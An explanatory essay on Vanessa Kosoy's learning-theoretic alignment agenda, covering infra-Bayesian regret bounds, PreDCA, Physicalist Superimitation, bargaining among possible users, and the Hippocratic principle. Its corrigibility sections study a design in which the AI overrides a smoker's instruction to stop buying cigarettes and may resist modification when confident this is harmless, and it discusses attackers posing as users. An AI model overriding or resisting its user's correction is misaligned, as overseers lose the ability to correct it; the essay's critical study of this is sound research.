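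In the infra-Bayesian version, each arm has a convex set of distributions, and the learner's benchmark is the best worst-case payoff. Suppose one arm pays 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.45, and another with a probability between 0.35 and 0.4. A learner that knew these ranges would choose the second arm, which guarantees an expected payoff of at least 350 over 1,000 rounds. Regret is how far a learner without this knowledge falls short of 350. Kosoy's paper on imprecise bandits analyses regret for a generalisation of linear bandits, where payoffs depend linearly on the arm's features. The true behaviour must match one of the learner's hypotheses, but each hypothesis can leave much of that behaviour unspecified.

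*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, by Appel and Kosoy, has a broader setting. Kosoy describes it as a generalisation of "decision making with structured observations", a framework in which a learner makes a decision and then observes an outcome. Appel and Kosoy replace the framework's single distributions with convex sets of distributions. They also extend its decision-estimation coefficients, which measure the trade-off between doing well now and gaining information. In a later comment under *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls the original coefficients a nearly universal theory of regret bounds for episodic reinforcement learning, where the agent starts afresh after each attempt.

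In *Ambiguous online learning*, Kosoy studies learners that may predict several labels at once. A prediction counts as correct if it includes the true label and contains no label that is "predictably wrong". Suppose the true hypothesis allows rain or snow tomorrow but rules out sunshine, and it rains. "Rain or snow" is a correct prediction, but "rain or sunshine" is not. The second condition stops a learner from succeeding by listing every possibility. Kosoy had described this paper in advance as a preliminary result in her search for a workable prior.

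None of these results covers a physicalist agent, for the following reasons:

- **Feedback.** The bandit learner sees its payoffs. A physicalist agent's loss depends on which programs the universe runs, and it may never observe much of that. Kosoy notes that ruling out traps isn't enough to make learning possible when rewards are hidden.
- **The agent's place in the model.** In the theorems, a decision is an input to the model from outside. In physicalism, it is the output of a program that the hypothesis itself describes, so a proof would have to deal with Definition 1.5.
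- **Repetition.** A bandit learner can return to the same arms after a mistake. PreDCA's AI has one history and one user.
- **Mathematics.** A physicalist agent is uncertain about the outputs of programs as well as about its surroundings, and it needs computing time to reduce that uncertainty.

The work has continued in 2026. *Stringological sequence prediction I*, a paper announced in April that links to Kosoy's agenda, is about prediction, which is simpler than acting in a world that contains the agent. No regret bound for physicalist agents seems to have appeared by October 2026.

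### From a specification to an algorithm

Kosoy and Appel's definitions specify the best policy but give no practical way to find it. With two actions, two observations and five decisions, there are 1 + 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 341 possible histories. A policy chooses an action for each, so a brute-force search would compare 2^341 policies, or more than 10^102. Inferring the user's goals is also difficult because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general.

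Kosoy does not intend an AI to carry out the specification literally. She points out that, for some small environments, efficient learning algorithms come close to ideal Bayesian behaviour without tracking every hypothesis, and she hopes for something similar with PreDCA. Her early toy models need not be computable. Later ones would limit the protocol's memory use first, and then its running time.

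Such an algorithm needs a prior designed with computation in mind. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy calls this a frugal universal prior and sets these requirements for it:

- It gives simpler hypotheses more weight.
- It is rich enough to include sophisticated models of the real world.
- For each hypothesis, an agent can find a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable time.
- If there are no traps, an efficient algorithm can learn which hypothesis is true with low regret.

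It is hard for an agent to use a rich model of the world and still compute quickly. A world of 100 objects with ten states each has 10^100 possible states, so an agent cannot consider them one by one and must exploit some structure in the world. Kosoy lists several candidate languages for describing such structure, but in her later comment she still considered the problem very much open. Traps also make planning hard, because finding the ideal Bayesian policy can then be intractable even with a few simple hypotheses.

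A short description doesn't guarantee fast learning either. Suppose an agent gets a reward only after entering a random 40-bit password. The password adds only 40 bits to the description of the world, but the agent needs around half a trillion attempts on average to guess it. Kosoy therefore suggests separating random information, such as the password, from the structure that an agent can reasonably learn.

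Deep learning might provide a shortcut. Kosoy finds it plausible that existing methods, such as the transformers behind language models, already learn something like the frugal universal prior. A mathematical theory of deep learning could then show that it has the guarantees she hopes for. She gives this work lower priority because many academics already work on it and because a breakthrough could also make AI more powerful. Her caution is understandable, but it means her own programme does little to test the hoped-for connection to current systems.

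Kosoy also acknowledges that safety might reduce performance. The unusual loss function and the adjustments to the prior that guard against traps and harmful side effects could make the AI less efficient than an unaligned competitor. Nobody can estimate the difference until there are better models.

### Combining the goals of different users

In the simplest version of the protocol, the AI takes the user's utility under each hypothesis and maximises the average, weighted by its prior. Kosoy thinks this is probably not the best method, because it misses bargains between users who exist only under different hypotheses.

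Suppose two hypotheses are equally likely, with Alice as the user in one and Bob in the other, and each of them cares somewhat about both worlds. The AI will learn from its observations which world it is in. In Alice's world, it can act purely for Alice, which gives her a utility of 10 and Bob 0, or make a small concession to Bob, which gives her 9 and him 4. In Bob's world, the choice is the same with the roles reversed. The simplest version of the protocol never makes concessions, so each user has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5. If the AI concedes in both worlds, both users do better, with an expected utility of 0.5 × 9 + 0.5 × 4 = 6.5 each.

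Kosoy suggests finding such bargains by having the AI infer each possible user's prior as well as their utility function. The AI would then perform Nash bargaining among all these users, choosing the policy that maximises the product of their gains over what the simplest version would give them. In the example, conceding in both worlds gives a product of 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Conceding only in Alice's world would lower her expected utility to 4.5, so she would have no reason to agree.

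Bargaining makes it more important to keep false users out. The proposed steps don't weight the users. If every possible user counted equally, one from a very improbable hypothesis would influence the outcome as much as the real one. An attacker whom the AI mistook for a user could then gain concessions in the real world, even if the AI thought the attacker's hypothesis unlikely. Weighting users by the probability of their hypotheses would reduce this risk, but the protocol would again depend on the unfinished prior.

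PreDCA also has no settled rule for handling several real users under the same hypothesis. Kosoy speculates that it may not need one, because the AI could arrange cooperation among everyone who could affect the creation of this AI or a similar one. That would return the protocol to something like its first version, which served all the human precursors together.

### Whether the AI would accept correction

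Alignment researchers call an AI corrigible if it lets people correct it or shut it down. PreDCA has no such requirement. Suppose the AI has concluded that a smoker values cigarettes, and he tells it to stop buying them. The AI serves the values he had before it could influence him. This removes any incentive to manipulate him, but it also means he can't simply overrule the AI, because it treats his instruction only as evidence of those earlier values. The AI has a reason to comply if he valued having his instructions obeyed, but if it is confident that he valued cigarettes more, it keeps buying them.

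Kosoy replies that corrigibility is not an especially natural concept, which makes it difficult to build. She instead wants the AI to serve the user's goals as judged by the user's beliefs. A user with well-defined goals and beliefs would rationally choose such an AI over any other. She thinks some weaker forms of corrigibility may be achievable, such as the Hippocratic principle, which roughly requires the AI not to make the user worse off.

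Her argument is persuasive for an AI that meets her standard, but people want corrigibility mainly as protection against an AI that has misunderstood them. No one has yet proved a limit on how badly PreDCA might misunderstand its user, and until someone does, the lack of a way to correct the AI remains a serious weakness.

Soto's longer-term objection is about lock-in. He doubts that even a very capable theory could separate the values people broadly share from the quirks and biases of their civilisation, and he fears that an AI permanently acting on some of those quirks could have awful consequences. Kosoy answered that she does not consider lock-in a meaningful concern. As Soto understood her, she wants to maximise her current preferences, which may well include humanity's long-term flourishing, and does not value some future potential independent of them. He accepted this but thought that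 most effective altruists would disagree. Kosoy replied that most of them are confused about ethics.

Her answer does not address Soto's worry about quirks, because an AI that mistook a bias for a value would make the mistake permanent, against the wishes of the person it served.

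## Physicalist Superimitation and related protocols

Several of the steps described so far took their present form in 2023, when Kosoy renamed the protocol Physicalist Superimitation. In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, she calls it a "hypothesized" protocol and a currently informal approach to creating a rigorous one. She thinks the case for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents is much stronger than the case for using it in this protocol, which is not the main reason for her research. She also expects the theory to help analyse other alignment schemes.

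She still claims two advantages for the protocol. As far as she can tell, no competing proposal has a comparable account of how to keep out unwanted optimisers. The protocol also barely restricts the AI's abilities. The AI pursues goals in the world directly, without having to predict what a person would do or keep to plans that people understand, and nothing limits its methods or the size of its impact. This makes the design competitive, but it also makes a mistake about the user's goals more harmful.

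### Doing better than the person imitated

In superimitation, an imitator receives the complete policy of another agent, the original, and pursues the same goals significantly better. Most research on inferring goals from behaviour aims only to match the original, or to beat it by being less erratic. Kosoy has to explain where the imitator's advantage comes from, because an original whose behaviour makes its goals perfectly clear is already acting optimally.

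Kosoy considers giving the imitator more actions and observations, but this can go wrong if the goals concern what the agent sees. For example, if the original wants to see a friend laugh, an imitator with the same goal might be satisfied once its own camera shows laughter. If the AI instead works alongside the original and tries to give it the observations it wants, the AI may build an experience machine, which supplies pleasant sights regardless of what is really happening. She hopes that a better theory of what goals are about will solve both problems, and physicalism offers one by defining goals over computations.

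She prefers to give the imitator more computing power. Both agents would approach optimal behaviour as they ran more computations, but the imitator would approach it faster. This fits the idea of an AI that thinks better than its user, rather than one that only has better sensors. She has not turned this idea into a theorem. Such a theorem would have to show that the gain from extra computing exceeds the harm from small errors in inferring the user's goals. She suggests starting with Cartesian agents, where the mathematics is simpler.

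### The 2023 specification beside PreDCA

For each physicalist hypothesis in its prior, the AI finds all the agents and keeps the hypothesis only if exactly one of them qualifies as the user. It then infers that user's goals from the time before the AI had any influence. Finally, it chooses the policy with the highest expected utility across the remaining hypotheses, using each hypothesis's own user to define utility there.

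| Step | PreDCA, 2022 | Physicalist Superimitation, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Find running programs | Bridge transform | Kept |
| Find agents | The measure g | Replaced by the bridge transform combined with ADAM, the agency measure based on description length |
| Narrow the candidates | Only agents that could have prevented the AI | Not in the specification |
| Choose whom to serve | All human precursors, later the nearest one | Replaced by the one agent in a tight causal loop with the AI early in its history |
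| Remove malign hypotheses | A classifier for suspicious precursors | Replaced by the requirement of exactly one user, and by the agreement conjecture |
| Protect the user's values from the AI | Serve the goals precursors had before the AI changed them | Kept, using causality to find where the AI's influence begins |
| Combine goals | Normalise and aggregate them, or let the hypotheses vote | Replaced by expected utility, with optional bargaining between possible users |

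Kosoy slightly prefers ADAM to a version based on the share of policies that do equally well, because she knows more about ADAM. An agent's ADAM score cannot be much greater than the length of its policy's description, so she interprets the score as the number of bits in that description that contribute to agency. Some policies come close to this limit. She does not know whether the same is true of the share-based version.

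She doesn't explain why the precursor test is missing. In 2022 she thought it was necessary because without it the AI could create an agent and make it the nominal user. The 2023 version may not need the test, since an agent created by the AI would have no past free of the AI's influence. But nobody has shown that this is enough, and such an agent might still count as a second user and cause the AI to discard the true hypothesis.

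Neither version settles how to compare users' utilities. Multiplying a utility function by ten leaves its owner's choices unchanged but gives that user ten times the influence on a sum. ADAM restricts utilities to between 0 and 1, but a user whose values run from 0.4 to 0.5 would still count for a tenth as much as one whose values use the whole range. If the baseline from which gains are measured is fixed, rescaling one user's utility doesn't change the result of Nash bargaining, because it multiplies every product of gains by the same number. But the baseline here is the policy selected by the simple sum, so scale still matters.

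### What the protocol takes for granted

*The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* attaches the following assumptions and open problems to the protocol.

| Assumption or open problem | Grade |
|---|---|
| A hypothesis determines which programs the universe runs | Proved for finite sets, given the definition of running |
| ADAM recognises agents | Defined for Cartesian agents |
| The bridge transform and ADAM together form an agent detector | Informal |
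| The detector finds the boundary between a person and the world | Informal |
| Some rule chooses between equivalent programs for the user | Informal |
| A causal loop singles out one user | Informal |
| The user has more or less well-defined goals | Informal |
| Extra computing power lets the AI outperform the user | Informal |
| The AI and its user come to compatible beliefs | Conjectured, but not yet in mathematical form |
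| The AI's prior is close enough to the user's | Informal |
| A practical algorithm can approximate the specification | Informal |

The agent detector also has to identify the user rather than the equipment that measures the user. If engineers attach sensors to a person's muscles and feed the signals to an AI, the AI may learn to refer to the sensors instead of the muscles. Kosoy hopes to avoid this by having the AI look for the person's program in its model of the universe, so that the definition of the user doesn't depend on any particular sensor.

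She leaves open whether to model the user as a physicalist agent or a Cartesian one, and sees three possible designs:

- **Physicalist user, physicalist AI.** In 2023 this required an explanation of why human values would obey the monotonicity principle. Kosoy has since added a note that this seems unnecessary.
- **Cartesian user, "transcartesian" AI.** The AI would describe the world from the user's privileged position instead of its own. Kosoy has only an early sketch of the mathematics.
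- **Cartesian user, physicalist AI.** The AI would translate the user's goals into physicalist ones. With monotonicity, it would ignore any wish that certain computations not run, though Kosoy thought this might not matter much, because the AI would have little incentive to run them.

The 2025 revision of the theory helps both designs with a physicalist AI. But the agreement conjecture covers only pairs of physicalist agents, so it does not apply to the third design, whose user is Cartesian. A transcartesian AI might agree with its user more easily, since both would describe the world from the same position, but it would presumably need bridge rules again, which simulators could exploit. Kosoy's current safety argument therefore applies directly only to the design with a physicalist user. That design depends on people being physicalist agents, which she considers unclear.

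### The order of work

Kosoy wants fairly good solutions to the main problems of the general theory before most of the work on the protocol begins. Researchers would then have to answer questions from outside computer science that affect the design or its guarantees. In the final stage, engineers might implement an algorithm with formal guarantees and verify those guarantees in the production code, or they might build something only loosely based on the model and argue that the differences do not matter. The second approach would be easier, but it would bring back some of the informal reasoning that the proofs were meant to replace.

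A critic feared that Kosoy and Appel might decide on their own that they had specified alignment correctly and build a superintelligence, although very few people understand their assumptions well enough to question them. Kosoy replied that she hopes to build one from some descendant of the protocol, but only after much more theory and extensive checks, including reducing the assumptions to a simple core, comparing them with findings in other sciences, and studying scaled-down models with interpretability tools. She would also go ahead only if other projects were about to produce an unaligned superintelligence and refused to agree to a pause. She supports a global moratorium that would bind her too, but without one she does not promise to wait for academic consensus.

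### What has been added since 2023

Kosoy later reviewed her own article, *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, apparently around the start of 2025. She lists four new publications: the article on quantum mechanics, her paper on bandits, Hanna Gabor's article on infra-Bayesian haggling, and Ali Cataltepe's on time complexity in string machines. Kosoy now considers haggling the most promising approach to systems of several agents. String machines are a way of building computational models from diagrams, and she hopes they will help describe complex worlds in a form an agent can compute with.

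None of the four is about the protocol. Haggling might eventually bear on the bargaining between possible users, but Kosoy does not make that connection. The only development she explicitly links to the protocol is the proposed solution to monotonicity, which was still a short note when she wrote the review. She calls monotonicity by far the biggest issue with physicalism and therefore with the protocol.

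Her work also covers metacognitive agents, which can run programs on an internal computer and learn from the results. She would use this ability to give the imitator its advantage. She also suspects that a measure of agency based on these agents would treat some of a person's inner mental life as communication with such a computer. By the time of the review, she had several new ideas about metacognitive agents and thought them increasingly important, but she had not yet completed an in-depth analysis.

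The other work in progress is part of the general theory. Appel was connecting his work on regret bounds to Garrabrant induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved them. Gergely Szűcs was studying rewards that the agent cannot observe, a problem the AI in the protocol would also face.

Kosoy writes that the bottleneck is a shortage of competent researchers, not of open problems. She had already disagreed with Soares's claim that alignment researchers do not "stack", meaning that adding people to a programme does little to speed it up. Her list of publications gives her some support, because it includes articles that Gabor and Cataltepe wrote as her scholars in MATS, a mentoring programme for alignment researchers. In January 2026 she advertised another mentorship, this time through the research organisation PIBBSS.

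Her claim is more convincing for the general theory than for the protocol. In the general theory, a newcomer can try to prove a regret bound for a particular class of problems. The protocol's problems, such as deciding whether a person is a Cartesian agent or defining agreement between agents that have no posterior beliefs, require someone to find the right question first. More researchers would help with that too, but the work is harder to divide among them.

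*Vanessa Kosoy's Shortform*, a running collection of short posts, also considers what an AI built this way should do. Some alignment researchers want a restricted AI to take a single drastic action that stops anyone from building a dangerous AI. Kosoy thinks it would be easier to align a full superintelligence, using something like Physicalist Superimitation. She would have its makers commit never to give anyone reason to regret supporting the project or failing to oppose it. They would also promise to obey international law except where breaking it was absolutely necessary to prevent a catastrophe on the scale of nuclear war. These commitments assume that people can get the AI to look for plans consistent with the commitments. The 2023 specification has no step for that, so the AI would keep its makers' promises only as far as the user's inferred goals required.

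### The Hippocratic principle

Kosoy's Hippocratic principle is older than PreDCA and less demanding. It requires that an AI not make things worse, in expectation according to the user's beliefs, than if the user had handled them alone. Kosoy's reason is that a designer can either run the AI they have or keep thinking about better designs. If the AI satisfies the principle, the designer can expect running it to be at least as good as continuing to think.

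The formal version concerns an AI and a user who share one set of controls, with the AI deciding who acts at each moment. It requires, for every event T at which someone might measure the outcome,

E over υ from ζ of [ (V_user(υ, T) − V_AI(υ, T))⁺ ] ≤ ε.

Here υ is a possible universe and ζ is the AI's prior over universes. V_user is the expected value at T, from the user's point of view, if the user acts alone, and V_AI is the expected value if the AI follows its policy. The superscript plus replaces negative numbers with zero, so benefits in one universe cannot offset harm in another.

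Suppose a smoker tells his AI to stop buying cigarettes. The AI is 95 per cent sure that he values smoking, and buying cigarettes would make him 10 units better off if he does and 10 units worse off if he doesn't. Buying them has an expected gain of 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 10 = 9, so an AI that maximises expected utility ignores the instruction. The Hippocratic calculation includes only the expected harm, 0.05 × 10 = 0.5. If ε is 0.1, this harm is over the limit and the AI has to stop.

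The protection depends on the prior. If the true universe has weight w in ζ, the definition limits the harm there to ε/w. With ε = 0.1 and w = 0.05, that limit is 2 units. But if malign hypotheses reduce w to 2^−100, the limit is too high to protect anyone. Kosoy would therefore still have to solve the problem of malign priors, even with this principle.

In 2022 Kosoy suggested combining PreDCA with the Hippocratic principle to prevent catastrophic mistakes made out of ignorance. The 2023 specification does not include the principle. Kosoy also sees it as a precise form of corrigibility. She thinks corrigibility makes sense only if one says which parts of a design may be flawed, because a mistake that can destroy an AI's alignment can presumably also destroy its willingness to accept correction. The principle assumes that the AI has reliable, though possibly incomplete, information about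 the user's policy and preferences. The AI may then resist a modification only if it is highly confident that resisting is harmless.

### How an AI might satisfy the principle

An AI can trivially satisfy the principle by always leaving control to the user. To do better, Kosoy outlines Hippocratic timeline-driven learning. The user works on a task that can only succeed or fail, and regularly reports her chances of success and failure over time if she continues alone. The AI learns to predict her behaviour and her reports. Kosoy counts any corruption of these reports as failure. A reader's example is a drug that makes the user more optimistic and less competent.

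The AI then uses quantilisation over short periods. Suppose the user gives herself a 30 per cent chance of eventual success and a 0.1 per cent chance of failing in the next hour. The AI samples 20 ways she might plausibly spend that hour and picks the one it expects to lead to the best report. The chance that it picks a corrupting one is at most 20 × 0.1 = 2 per cent. If her estimate rises to 35 per cent when the choice is not corrupting, her real chance of success is at least 0.98 × 35 = 34.3 per cent, and the AI can repeat the process. It could not safely sample whole courses of action this way, because 70 per cent of them end in failure and some of those may end with a false report of success.

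The guarantee requires accurate short-term reports. If the real chance of failing within the hour is 5 per cent, the same calculation gives a limit of 100 per cent and so guarantees nothing. A reader also objected that the AI would succeed only through situations that people recognise as good, whereas chess programs beat people partly with moves that people misjudge. He thought this might be a weakness of quantilisation rather than of the principle.

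Kosoy calls this outline a useful feasibility proof and notes that more information or stronger assumptions would improve its guarantees. The principle is defined, but the argument that this protocol satisfies it is informal. Both the definition and the argument use ordinary expectations over a single prior, and there seems to be no published proof of a Hippocratic guarantee in an infra-Bayesian setting.

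### Learning to copy a person

A simpler approach is to train an AI to behave as a person would. At most, one could hope to prove that it acts approximately like that person and is therefore about as safe and capable. Kosoy explains that this may be easier than learning to act well in the world directly, because a learner with enough computing power could include a human mind among its hypotheses, but not the whole world. A guarantee for the realizable case would then be enough, and the learner would acquire the human's ability to cope with a world too complex to model.

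In practice, events in that complex world also affect what the person does, and the learner needs enough data to average out their influence. Kosoy notes that in known convergence results of this kind, the amount of data needed grows with the length of the stretches of coherent thought. Ten thousand hours of recorded work contain 10,000 examples of a one-hour task but only about ten of a 1,000-hour project. An AI might therefore learn to do many jobs before it could imitate a researcher, whose work also goes beyond what is in the training data.

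In the GPT-3 era, Kosoy used this argument to describe a possible "imitation plateau", in which AI would come close to human ability and automate much of the economy but would not easily go further. It could still run faster than a person or imitate someone on an unusually good day. A commenter replied that many imitators working together could produce training data for a stronger one, soon ending the plateau. Kosoy answered that the combined system might be too complex for the next learner to represent, but agreed that the plateau could be short.

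The basic idea of iterated distillation and amplification is to train a new model on the combined work of many copies. Kosoy expects her general theory to help analyse this, among other schemes, but she has not published an infra-Bayesian guarantee for it or for imitation in general. Plain imitation may not need such a guarantee if the person is among the learner's hypotheses. Physicalist Superimitation cannot rely on that assumption, because its AI has to act on a world too complex for it to model.
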